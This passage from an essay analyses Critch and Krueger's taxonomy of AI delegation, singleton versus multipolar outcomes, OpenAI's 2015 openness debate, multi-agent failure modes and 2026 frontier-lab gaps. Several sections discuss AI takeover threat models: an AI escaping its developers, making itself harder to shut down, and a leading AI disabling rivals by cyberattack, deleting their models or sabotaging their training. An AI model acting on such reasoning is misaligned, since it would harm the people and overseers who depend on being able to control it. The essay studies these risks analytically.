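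Critch and Krueger listed three times as many directions under single/single delegation as under multi/multi, even though they warned against concentrating on single/single. This is partly because they put any direction that was useful for several kinds of delegation under the earliest one. For example, research on making AI systems easier to inspect would help people understand one system or many, but it counts only as single/single. The totals therefore reflect where directions first become useful and are not a ranking, which Critch and Krueger declined to give.

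The zero for single/multi control reflects a real gap. Critch and Krueger describe problems there, such as what it means to shut down an AI that has already sent its code to another machine, but they could not name specific research to do next and left that to others.

Critch's own priorities are clearer in a follow-up, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020), which rates existing fields. He based his views mostly on his work for the longer report and called all the scores entirely subjective. Preference learning, which aims to teach AI what people want and is one of the 12 single/single directions, scores only 1 out of 10 for helpfulness. Its score for neglect falls from 5 in 2015 to 1 in 2020 and a predicted 0 in 2030, so he expected others to do this work anyway. But he did not simply favour research on many systems, since he gave multi-agent reinforcement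 learning, in which several AI systems learn in a shared environment, only 2 for helpfulness.

The Future of Life Institute's interview with Critch about the report covered the idea that existential risk is most likely to come from externalities, which are harms to people outside a decision or deal, such as pollution. This too suggests that he was not most worried about one AI disobeying its owner.

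Some of the research directions conflict. Suppose a committee oversees an AI and one member suspects that it is dangerous. She may want to meet privately with the committee to propose shutting it down, because the AI might make itself harder to stop if it learned of the proposal. But an AI that can predict the committee's discussions could fill in details missing from its instructions. Critch and Krueger propose research on both keeping such meetings private and predicting them, and acknowledge that the two aims conflict.

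Other directions, including Critch and Russell's work on plans that people with different beliefs can accept, would make it easier for rivals to share one AI. Besides reducing the pressure to race, sharing might prevent some reckless projects. Suppose two companies would each independently approve 20% of a set of dangerous projects. If each can act alone with its own AI, 36% of the projects will go ahead, compared with 4% if they share an AI and both must agree. Real companies often make the same mistakes, so the benefit could be much smaller. Critch and Krueger also warn that companies governing AI together might collude against the public or talk each other out of their doubts.

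One multi/multi research direction is to find jobs in which nobody has a reason to replace a human with AI. Critch and Krueger illustrate the problem with a businesswoman who writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire specialists to raise their search rankings, so she pays a firm to design her pages. When she falls behind again, she lets the firm choose her headlines. Competition eventually leads her to hand over all the writing, though she makes each decision herself.

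Researchers could also study relationships among AI systems, including wars and unexpected alliances. If powerful systems could keep one another in check, having several might make people safer. If their relationships proved too complex to make safe, Critch and Krueger thought researchers could argue for policies allowing "at most one very powerful AI system", or none if people could not share one safely. They therefore did not assume that a world with many powerful systems was unavoidable or desirable. However, the multiplicity thesis predicts strong incentives to break such a policy, which would make it hard to enforce.

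### Which earlier writers they drew on

Parts of the report resemble earlier work, but people can reach similar ideas independently. The reference list and acknowledgements provide better evidence of influence.

| Writer | Subjects of the citations | Missing from the reference list |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Superintelligence, races to build AI, extinction, dangerous information | His papers on singletons and on human evolution |
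| Yudkowsky | AI as a global risk, errors in judging risk, AI that builds other AI | *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* |
| Christiano | Learning from human feedback, AI that helps people deliberate | *What failure looks like* |
| Hanson | An economy of emulations | All his work except *The Age of Em* |
| Drexler | None | *Reframing Superintelligence* |

Critch and Krueger's clearest debt is to Bostrom. They list seven works he wrote alone or as first author, plus the model of AI races he developed with Armstrong and Shulman. They also say he had already examined at length how people might deploy an AI that humanity could not survive, but with narrower assumptions about the AI.

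Their machine economy resembles the competitive economies that Hanson and Bostrom described, but they cite neither for it. They mention Hanson only when asking whether humanity would be extinct if emulations survived and biological humans did not. They credit Turing with the idea that a machine economy could be prepotent, although the passage they quote is about machines taking control and does not mention companies or trade. The hope that AI systems might keep one another in check resembles Drexler's, but the report does not refer to him.

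Critch and Krueger cite no source for the division into four kinds of delegation. They say they adopt these terms because delegation becomes more complex as the numbers of stakeholders and AI systems grow. The closest earlier work they cite for multi/single delegation is Critch's paper with Russell.

Critch may have picked up other ideas in conversation. He thanks 18 people for discussions of existential risk from AI that each lasted at least three uninterrupted hours. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Christiano are among them, but Hanson and Drexler are not. Allan Dafoe, who had written with Zwetsloot about harms without a culprit, gave editorial feedback, as did Richard Ngo. Any of these people could have influenced the classification, but Critch does not say which of them, if any, did. Critch and Krueger also refer to a "so-called 'multi-polar' development path" without citing a source for the term.

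Critch and Krueger compared their work with five technical research agendas from 2014 to 2018 to show what it added. They found that four did not directly address AI serving several stakeholders. The exception, by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, touched on the subject in its discussion of law and ethics. Critch and Krueger made no such comparison with the literature on singletons, emulation economies or AI services.

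## Whether earlier writers kept the two counts apart

Critch and Krueger did not explain how their classification relates to the older contrast between a singleton and a multipolar outcome. One criticism of that contrast is that it merges the number of AI systems with the number of people or institutions directing them. Someone who hears that the future will be "unipolar" may picture one enormous machine, or one government with a million obedient machines. The main worry in the first case is whether the machine will do what its makers intended, and in the second it is what the government intends.

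The criticism fits some writers much better than others, because people have used polarity to count at least three different things.

### Agencies, superintelligences and states

Bostrom counted agencies at the top of the world order. He wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals. A world government could therefore run a million AI systems for billions of voters who disagree with each other and still be a singleton.

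Bostrom would also count all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures together as one agency if they came to accept the same basic values. Suppose a thousand companies each build an advanced AI, all the companies and their AIs end up with the same values, and there are no other powers. There would be a thousand AI systems but only one agency under Bostrom's definition. So Bostrom did distinguish the number of AI systems from the number of rulers.

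Some later writers moved from counting agencies to counting superintelligences. Grace's guide *Superintelligence 17* agrees with Bostrom in defining a multipolar scenario as one in which "no single agent takes over the world". But it also suggests the research question "How likely is one superintelligence, versus many intelligences?" That is a different question, since one government could own all the intelligences. A reader of the guide suggested that a group might create a multipolar outcome by copying an almost finished superintelligence so that the copies would compete. If the group kept control of all the copies and had no rivals, the world would have many AIs but still only one ruler.

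The phrase "singleton AI" reflects the same change. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, accepted Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments for why "a singleton AI is a more important source of existential risk". Bostrom used "singleton" for a world order that an AI might or might not rule, but Manheim used it for a type of AI.

Counting superintelligences is sometimes a sensible way to count powers. According to the introduction to a 2025 podcast interview by Rodriguez, if only a handful of superintelligent systems exist, "those few minds will effectively control everything", and nobody yet knows how to specify what values they will have. If people can't control superintelligences, each one may well be a separate power. But the count is wrong when the AIs obey their owners, because one owner may have a thousand of them.

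Other writers on AI stayed closer to the way international relations scholars count states. They counted the governments and companies that have AI, however many systems each one owns.

### Sorting the earlier scenarios

The table sorts the main scenarios by the number of stakeholders and the number of systems, as in the 2020 taxonomy, and also by the number of independent powers at the top and whether humans still delegate. Several entries depend on details that the original writers did not specify.

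| Scenario | AI systems | Human stakeholders | Top-level powers | Do humans still delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World government that uses AI | Any number | One if the government is united, otherwise several | One | Yes |
| Unrivalled AI that escapes control | One | One project at first, then none | One | No |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | One | In effect one, an idealised humanity | One | Once, at the launch |
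| Race between teams | One per team | One per team | Several during the race; the model stops there | Yes |
| Economy of free ems | Vast numbers, if ems count as AI | Human investors, plus ems if they count as people | Several | Partly, since humans own shares but ems run the firms |
| Comprehensive AI services | Thousands or more | Any number | Any number | Yes |
| Christiano's gradual loss of control | Millions | Many | Several at first, unclear later | Yes, with less and less effect |

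The first three scenarios are all singletons, so the old distinction groups together a parliament that uses AI, an AI that has overthrown the parliament, and an AI that carries out what humanity would want on reflection.

Hanson's ems and Christiano's millions of systems both belong to multipolar worlds, at least at first. Free ems work for themselves and owe humans little beyond respect for human property. Christiano's systems are supposed to work for humans but fail to. The word "multipolar" covers both cases, so it doesn't specify whom the systems were meant to work for.

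Drexler's services could have one controller or many, depending on who owns them, so we can't infer the number of controllers from how the AI is built.

The 2020 taxonomy has a different gap in that it does not record power. A united world government with a million AI systems and a delivery company with twenty self-driving vans are both examples of single/multi delegation. CEV falls in roughly the same cell as Maria's grocery assistant.

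Critch and Krueger considered power, but not as part of their classification. Their term "prepotent" compares an AI with humanity as a whole. In one research direction, they suggested asking whether one group is "relatively prepotent" over another, meaning that its technology would dominate the other group's. They thought countries might sign a treaty against this. Relative prepotence is close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

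The number of powers can also change while the numbers of stakeholders and systems stay the same. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, the AI systems that serve a single institution cooperate unexpectedly well and can bargain as a group with states or large corporations. The world then has a new power, although nobody has built another AI or gained a share in controlling one.

### When no human is in charge

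The taxonomy requires at least one stakeholder, which must be a person or a human institution. An AI that has escaped and pursues its own goals has no stakeholders, so it doesn't belong in any of the four cells.

Critch and Krueger knew that this could happen. In one of their scenarios, an AI adopts its own release as a goal and gets out without its developers' permission. They also pointed out that some machines, such as the internet, already have no owner and are hard to shut down by legitimate means. They treated such cases as risks to prevent rather than kinds of delegation, which is reasonable, since nobody delegates to an AI that ignores everyone. But this makes their classification more useful before a loss of control than after one, while Bostrom's question about who is at the top applies equally well at both times.

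Ems raise a different problem because they could count as either AI systems or stakeholders. If Ruth's copies are AI systems, a law firm that employs a thousand of them is an example of single/multi delegation. If they are people, they may have AI assistants of their own, which would make them stakeholders. Critch and Krueger set aside whether emulations are human because they suspected the answer would make little difference to most current approaches to preventing extinction. But it matters a great deal when describing Hanson's economy, because nearly all the workers there are ems.

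Counting can be difficult even in everyday cases. Critch and Krueger note that a self-driving car has to protect its passenger well enough that the manufacturer or taxi company keeps them as a customer. Manufacturers must also keep their cars from collectively causing traffic jams. Suppose one car carries one passenger along an empty road. If only the passenger counts as a stakeholder, this is single/single delegation. If the manufacturer also counts, because it decides how cautiously the car drives, the same journey is multi/single. The same question arises for Maria's assistant if the firm that built it takes a commission from one supermarket.

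### The dispute over OpenAI in 2015

Uncertainty about what to count affected a public argument in December 2015, when researchers and investors founded OpenAI as a non-profit company. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The original wording included a safety condition. The day after the launch, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the sentence as ending "as is possible safely".

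Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-chairs, explained the plan in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes at length. Musk presented the choice as "many AIs, or a small number of AIs" and thought many was probably good. Altman wanted everyone to be able to use what OpenAI built, rather than "just Google". Levy asked whether this would also help a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor. He thought the world would be in much more danger if Dr. Evil had a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else.

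Musk talked about the number of AIs, but he and Altman were mainly worried about the number of people in control. A million AIs run by Google would not address that worry. A town library that owned one AI and let every resident use it would do more. Open publication tends to raise both numbers, however, because each person who downloads a program can run a separate copy.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, argued that OpenAI was worrying about the wrong danger. He imagined a version of the 1920s in which rich and educated people feared that one country would monopolise atomic weapons. Their physicists discovered a bomb that anyone could make from the parts of a Model T car, but a small mistake in building it would destroy half the world. They posted the instructions to every household so that no country could dominate the others, and within a week everyone was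 dead.

In Alexander's version of the AI race, Dr. Good tests an AI for years before switching it on, while Dr. Amoral skips the tests and so would win a fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give that team a lead. If Dr. Good publishes everything, the lead disappears, and the most careless person in the world sets the pace.

The number of people able to build the AI is crucial to this argument. If each of a thousand teams has an independent 1% chance of launching a dangerous AI without testing it, at least one almost certainly will. Altman might answer that the other teams' AIs would contain the damage. That depends on how quickly the damage spreads and whether attack is easier than defence, so the number of teams alone doesn't settle the matter.

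Alexander also questioned whether anyone would control these AIs. He said that if Dr. Evil managed to use a superintelligence, we should "cry tears of joy", because it would mean that somebody had learned how to control one. He thought progress might be too fast for anyone to learn this. He scored species' intelligence by how much evolution each had needed, putting cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100. The last tenth of a point took our ancestors from being frequent prey for lions to having to protect lions by law. If AI crossed that range in weeks, there would be little time between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody controls the AIs. The scale is invented, so it illustrates a fast takeoff but provides little evidence for one.

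Alexander therefore distinguished the number of AIs from the number of controllers better than Musk did. He allowed for many AIs with no human controllers, a case that doesn't fit the 2020 taxonomy either. He also agreed that if AI improved slowly and people could adjust it as they went, the important question would be who controlled it, and OpenAI's approach would make the most sense.

Even in that case, Alexander thought its founders exaggerated the danger of a monopoly. He noted that Microsoft had seemed unbeatable until Apple and Google overtook it, and he thought a government would probably act against any company that became a quarter as powerful as the government itself. He also thought that Google taking over the world would still be much better than extinction. He is right about that, but he gave little attention to Bostrom's warning that a bad singleton might last forever.

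Others at OpenAI accepted part of his argument. In an email that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, agreed that if takeoff were fast and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware. Most people can't afford that hardware, so free software doesn't give everyone equal control. Sutskever expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science.

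OpenAI made a similar change in a later statement of its mission. It promised to distribute the benefits of artificial general intelligence, whereas it had earlier promised to distribute AI itself as widely as possible. One laboratory could keep the new promise with one AI under its sole control if it shared the profits with everybody. The recipients would be beneficiaries, but they would be stakeholders in the 2020 sense only if they could also tell the AI what to do.

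Some people in the wider debate discussed control more directly. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) analysed which parts of AI research should be open and which closed, and thought many people were right to fear "concentrating power to create AGI and determine its values". In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander and defended a petition for openness about what AI does and how it works. He hoped to turn public opinion against secret, large-scale projects. Public scrutiny could restrain the people who control AI without adding to their number, though the petition also called for open-source AI.

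### Manheim on failures among many agents

Critch and Krueger were not the first to complain that AI safety researchers concentrated on one AI at a time. Manheim made the complaint in 2018. Researchers already knew that a single AI can score well on a measure without achieving the goal behind it. Manheim studied how such failures happen when several agents interact and each has only a rough model of what the others will do. He described five kinds:

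- **Accidental steering.** Agents together push a system further than any of them expected. Several fishing fleets might each take a reasonable catch from their own waters until the whole fish population collapses.
- **Coordination failure.** Agents clash even though their goals are compatible, as when scientists spend so much time competing for grants that they do less science.
- **Adversarial optimisation.** One agent exploits the gaps in another's model of the world. For example, a trader might buy shares to trick other traders into following, and then profit from the change in price.
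- **Input spoofing and filtering.** One agent gives another false evidence or hides true evidence. Fake reviews in a rating system are an example.
- **Goal co-option.** An attacker gets into the computer that an agent depends on and changes its goals, data or output.

A numerical example illustrates one of his models of accidental steering. Five programs each control a quantity *x* and can see only their own. Everyone gains an amount equal to the total until it passes a threshold *T*, after which everyone loses that amount. If *T* is 100 and each program sets *x* at 18, the total is 90 and everyone gains 90. If each raises *x* to 22, the total is 110 and everyone loses 110, although each program sees only a small improvement in its own number.

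Manheim also used poker to show how quickly interaction becomes complicated. By his count, Texas Hold'em without betting has about 2.8 trillion possible situations for two players and 3.3 quadrillion for three, so adding the third player multiplies the number by more than a thousand. Betting makes the game even harder, because each player must work out what the others' bets reveal and whether they are bluffing.

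Poker players normally play for themselves, so the number of players is also the number of controllers. But Manheim's definition of a multi-agent failure requires only that an agent do worse by its own standards because of what other agents do, and it does not mention controllers. The calculation for his five programs would be the same whether they belonged to five companies or to one.

Counting stakeholders adds to Manheim's analysis because fixing the problem is different for one company than for five. A single company could add up the five numbers and limit each program to 20. Five companies might first have to reveal their numbers to competitors, agree on who should cut back, and check that nobody cheated.

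He was also less concerned with extinction than Critch and Krueger, who were asking how interacting systems might kill everyone. He thought the failures so far had done little damage, though he expected them to become worse as agents became more sophisticated. One of his examples was two simple pricing programs on Amazon that raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

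### Clifton on conflict between powerful actors

Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2019–2020), came closer to the taxonomy's subject. It covers ways to avoid conflict between AI systems powerful enough to change the world as much as farming or industry did, whether those systems are general agents or Drexler's specialised services. It also covers people who use narrow but powerful AI tools to fight each other.

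Clifton drew heavily on research into why states go to war even when both sides would be better off with a settlement. Suppose two countries claim a territory that each values at 100. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side loses 20 by fighting. War is worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to the first country and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to the second. If both trust a computer simulation that gives the same odds, they can let one run of the simulation decide who gets the territory. The expected values are then 60 and 40, so each side gains the 20 it would have lost by fighting.

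The plan fails if the loser attacks anyway, so the countries need a way to bind themselves to it in advance. AI might provide one, for example by letting each side inspect the other's program. But binding commitments can also be dangerous. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. Clifton worried that AI systems or their owners might rush to make threats they could not withdraw.

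The agenda uses polarity to count states, laboratories and other organisations. Clifton thought that, at first sight, a single dominant actor would make conflict less likely once it was in charge, but the agenda warns that the answer is probably less simple, citing the long disagreement in international relations about which number of powers is safest. This use of polarity is close to a count of states, and it doesn't confuse owners with their AI systems.

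Elsewhere, the agenda switches freely between discussing AI systems and the people who oversee them. This does little harm for Clifton's purposes. To analyse a negotiation, you need to know who the parties are, what they want and what they can do. A party might be a country, a country advised by AI, or an AI acting alone. The method can therefore handle escaped AIs and free ems, which don't fit the 2020 taxonomy. But it gives less guidance about what happens inside a party, for instance when a country's ministers disagree about what to tell their AI.

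The two projects also had different motives. Clifton's institute, the Center on Long-Term Risk, wanted mainly to prevent AI systems from deliberately causing suffering on an enormous scale. It named Critch and Krueger's study in a description of its own work, as an example of similar work with other motives. Clifton later joined more than forty other researchers in writing a broader study, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

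### Whether the taxonomy was new

A sceptic could say that Critch and Krueger only gave new names to old problems. For single/multi delegation, computer scientists had since 2002 used a standard mathematical model in which several units with a common purpose each choose what to do while seeing only part of the situation. Economists had studied several principals who share one agent, which they called "common agency", since the 1980s. Yudkowsky's CEV was partly an attempt to settle what an AI should do when people want different things.

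Multi/multi delegation was not new either. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program and the programs can read one another. Critch and Krueger cite this work, along with the 2002 model.

Even the multiplicity thesis has obvious precedents. Alexander pointed out in 2015 that the United States soon lost its monopoly on nuclear weapons, partly because the Soviet Union stole the designs. Companies also copy successful products, and could be expected to copy a successful AI. If the problems and the reasons to expect them were already familiar, a four-cell table might seem a small contribution.

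These ideas were familiar in other fields, but most of the AI safety agendas that Critch and Krueger reviewed left out the problem of several stakeholders. One from 2014 is about how to ensure that an agent will "assist and cooperate with its programmers". Another, from 2016, is about how to keep an AI's behaviour "aligned with the interests of the operators". Both phrases are plural, but the researchers in effect assumed that the programmers or operators would agree. Anyone who uses the taxonomy has to state that assumption, because groups that agree and groups that disagree belong in different cells.

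I find this reply convincing, but it supports only a modest claim. Critch and Krueger gave AI researchers a simple way to ask whether a solution for one owner and one system would still work with more of either. They did not discover that owners disagree or that machines interfere with one another. Neither Manheim nor Clifton had sorted research problems by both the number of owners and the number of systems. Manheim had varied the number of agents without counting their owners separately, and Clifton had studied the parties to a conflict without separating each party from its machines.

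A classification is useful when it helps people notice what is missing. When Critch and Krueger looked for work on how one stakeholder can keep control of many AI systems, they mostly found work on running computer networks, most of it in patents. The patents described ways to shut down a faulty machine or put an idle one to sleep. These methods seemed to depend on machines following fixed rules, so they offered little help with machines that learn their own ways of working together.

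## Whether one system or many will dominate

The 2020 taxonomy leaves out how much power each actor has, so knowing which of its four cells a world belongs to is not enough to tell whether one actor could overrule the others. It helps to ask separately how many capable AI systems exist, how many developers are close to the lead, and whether any of them could overpower the rest. For example, five companies could be about equally advanced in June, and one of them could disable the other four in July.

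### A race between attack and defence

Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, modelled such an attempt in *The Polarity Problem*. They imagine two AIs that plan strategically, seek power and act for themselves. The leader has a reason to disable the follower, which might otherwise get in its way. The follower, knowing this, has a reason to protect itself. Their lag-attack-defence model reduces the contest to four lengths of time:

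- Takeoff time (*TT*) runs from an AI's creation until it is acting on its own and able to plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (*LT*) is how much later the follower's takeoff begins.
- Attack time (*AT*) is how long the leader then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (*DT*) is how long the follower needs to protect itself.

If the leader's takeoff begins at time zero, the leader can attack at *TT* + *AT*. The follower's defences are ready at *LT* + *TT* + *DT*. The leader wins if *TT* + *AT* < *LT* + *TT* + *DT*. Takeoff time cancels out, which leaves *AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

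Suppose the leading AI needs 30 days to prepare an attack, and the follower, which is 20 days behind, needs 15 days to prepare a defence. The leader wins because the defence would not be ready until day 35. If the follower is only 10 days behind, it finishes its defence on day 25, five days before the attack, and both AIs survive. Both results hold whether takeoff lasts a week or ten years.

This is surprising, because Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano had disagreed mostly about the speed of takeoff. Speed can still matter indirectly, because an AI that is already superintelligent when its takeoff ends might need hours to attack, while a weaker one might need months. Takeoff time also cancels out only if both takeoffs last equally long. If the leader's takes 60 days and a less careful follower's takes 40, with the original lag of 20 days, the leader attacks on day 90, but the follower has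 been safe since day 75.

### Where a probability of 0.92 comes from

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to work from rough guesses. Their example assumes that the lag is probably months, that attack and defence each take days, and that defence takes about half as long as attack. They give a probability to each possible ordering of the three times:

| Longest | Middle | Shortest | Probability | Does the leader win? |
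|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | Attack | Defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag | Defence | Attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence | Attack | Lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence | Lag | Attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack | Lag | Defence | 0.04 | Perhaps |
| Attack | Defence | Lag | 0.04 | Perhaps |

If the lag alone is longer than the attack, the leader strikes before the follower finishes its takeoff. If defence alone takes longer than attack, the leader wins even without a head start. These four cases have a combined probability of 0.92. The leader may still win when attack takes longest, as it did with times of 30, 20 and 15 days, so 0.92 is a lower bound on its chance of winning.

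The figure depends almost entirely on the guess that lags last months and attacks take days. Suppose instead that the lag averages 15 days, an attack 30 and a defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1 days. If the times are normally distributed, *LT* + *DT* − *AT* has a mean of −12 days and a standard deviation of about 4.4, so the leader has only about a 0.3% chance of winning.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attack probably takes less time than defence, at least in cyber warfare when neither side has invested much. If a program has 100 flaws and attacker and defender each find one at random, the chance that the defender has fixed the one the attacker will use is 1%. If both find all 100, the attacker has nothing left to exploit. So the advantage may pass to the defender as both sides invest more, and a laboratory that finds and fixes its flaws before its AI takes off shortens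 *DT* in advance.

### Two systems, fixed roles and no bargaining

The simple model has only two AIs. The leader always attacks, the follower always defends, and they never bargain. The single attack either succeeds completely or fails.

A leader that weighed the consequences might hold back. Suppose it values victory at 100 and leaving its rival alone at 60. If it values a failed attack at 50, attacking is the better choice whenever the chance of success is above 20%. If a failed attack would bring retaliation, and the leader values that outcome at −500, the chance has to be above 93%, so an AI that put its chances at 92% would leave its rival alone.

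Letting each AI choose between attack and defence makes little difference by itself, because the leader will probably attack before a follower does. Uncertainty about which AI is ahead matters more. An AI that may be behind has less reason to expect its own attack to succeed and more reason to fear a rival's, so it will tend to defend.

Adding rivals also makes a single winner less likely, because the leader has to defeat all of them and divide its resources among the attacks. If it had an independent 92% chance against each of ten rivals, its chance of beating all ten would be about 43%. The chances would not be independent if all ten rivals used software with the same flaw, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see some protection in varied software. They also warn that more projects make it harder for humanity to agree not to build such AIs at all.

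The most doubtful assumption may be that the AIs never bargain, since both could gain by avoiding a fight, as in Clifton's example of two countries. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the follower has no reason to make concessions to a leader that can accept them and attack anyway. Several AIs could survive if they could make binding commitments by inspecting each other's programs, or if trade with the follower were valuable enough. They might also become so closely tied that they amounted to a singleton.

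The AIs in this model have no owners. If an AI obeyed a company, the company would decide whether to attack and would have to consider courts, governments and its own employees. Two AIs that obeyed the same owner would have no reason to fight.

### What would tip the balance

The AI researcher Beren Millidge considered the question more broadly in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026). He called a future under one AI "monotheism" and a future in which many AIs of roughly equal power persist "polytheism". He asked what an AI would need to rule alone.

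Millidge argued that for one system to dominate, the time it takes to double its own ability must be much shorter than its lead over the next project. Training a successor seems to take three to six months at present, so a leader three months ahead could train at most one before its rival began. Yudkowsky's older scenarios assumed doublings within seconds or hours. Millidge thinks those scenarios relied on an AI thinking at roughly the speed of a computer chip, billions of steps a second, whereas current models produce a few thousand tokens a second at most.

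Diminishing returns would also shrink a lead. Suppose two AIs follow the same path three months apart and ability grows with the square of time. When the leader has had six months and the follower three, the leader is four times as capable (36 against 9). When the leader has had two years, it is only 1.3 times as capable (576 against 441). Millidge finds weak signs that returns diminish, since developers have had to multiply their computing power each time to reduce a model's errors by the same amount. Chips and power stations also take months or years to build. But he admits that an AI might learn new skills without retraining, as people do, which would make each cycle of improvement much shorter.

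The leader would then have to turn its intelligence into power before its rivals caught up. Winning elections or buying up the world's computing power would probably take too long. A cyberattack could be much quicker, and might involve deleting a competitor's models or planting small errors that spoiled the competitor's training runs unnoticed. Millidge thinks that cyber conflict generally favours the defender, especially one with AI engineers of its own, though he suspects that a true superintelligence would be very good at attacking. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards the view that it favours the attacker. Which side has the advantage may depend on how much the defenders have already spent.

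Even a leader that never attacked could outgrow everyone, because a larger economy can invest more. Millidge compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, where more land brings more cities, then more soldiers, and then more land. Human players usually stop this by allying against whoever is ahead. Suppose the leader has 40 units of power and three rivals have 20 each, or 60 together. If the leader grows by 10% a month and the rivals grow by 5%, the leader overtakes the alliance in about nine months. The rivals have to recognise the danger and act before then.

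Millidge concluded, without much confidence, that a lasting group of several AIs is more likely than a single ruler. He also noted that security that stops a misaligned AI from sabotaging other laboratories would stop an aligned AI from disabling misaligned rivals. He added that a project with no hope of winning the race may still have a reason to compete, because staying close leaves the winner less time to take over. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, a close competitor like this makes the leader cut back on safety.

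### How close the developers are

In autumn 2026 at least three companies were near the front of AI development. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on this index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with another Claude model a little below them, the closest Google had been to the front since February.

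Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly released proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Kimi's gap had been 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, so the gap grows until the next open-weight release and then shrinks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the same cycle and cites an average gap of about four months on Epoch's index.

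The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model scores as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. This gap matters more to whether one system will dominate than the gap on the general index does, because a cyberattack is the quickest way Millidge could think of to disable a rival.

These comparisons cover only publicly available models. If two companies release equally good models on the same day, but one finished three months earlier, the public gap is zero despite a real lag of three months. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. OpenAI has confirmed part of this by publishing a result for an internal model that is ahead of anything it has released.

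### Is OpenAI pulling away?

That result appears in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He released a record of the company's loss during pretraining, the first stage of training, before a model learns from rewards. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and is the logarithm of perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

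The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

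A sudden acceleration in one company could be the start of a decisive lead or a one-off. In a LessWrong reply in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research along with unused computing power. If so, part of the sharp fall is OpenAI catching up with where it would have been, and that gain need not compound. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but possible because the sample of code is small.

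Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. Lorica (*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR wrote on 5 December that the trend in OpenAI's loss has a break that does not appear in two capability indexes. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use longer output.

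OpenAI's curve alone cannot show that the company is ahead, because that depends on how other companies are doing. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss, which has also been falling. The two companies' numbers are hard to compare because they split text into different units and train on different data. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks has also sped up, but is unsure of the cause (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). The evidence that the race is speeding up is therefore stronger than the evidence that the gap between companies is widening.

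It is still unsettled whether there will be a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps improving AI software without more computing power. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so past progress may partly reflect growing computing power. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that this makes an explosion less likely, but guesses that the effect is small because companies probably remeasure their progress every few months. He wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

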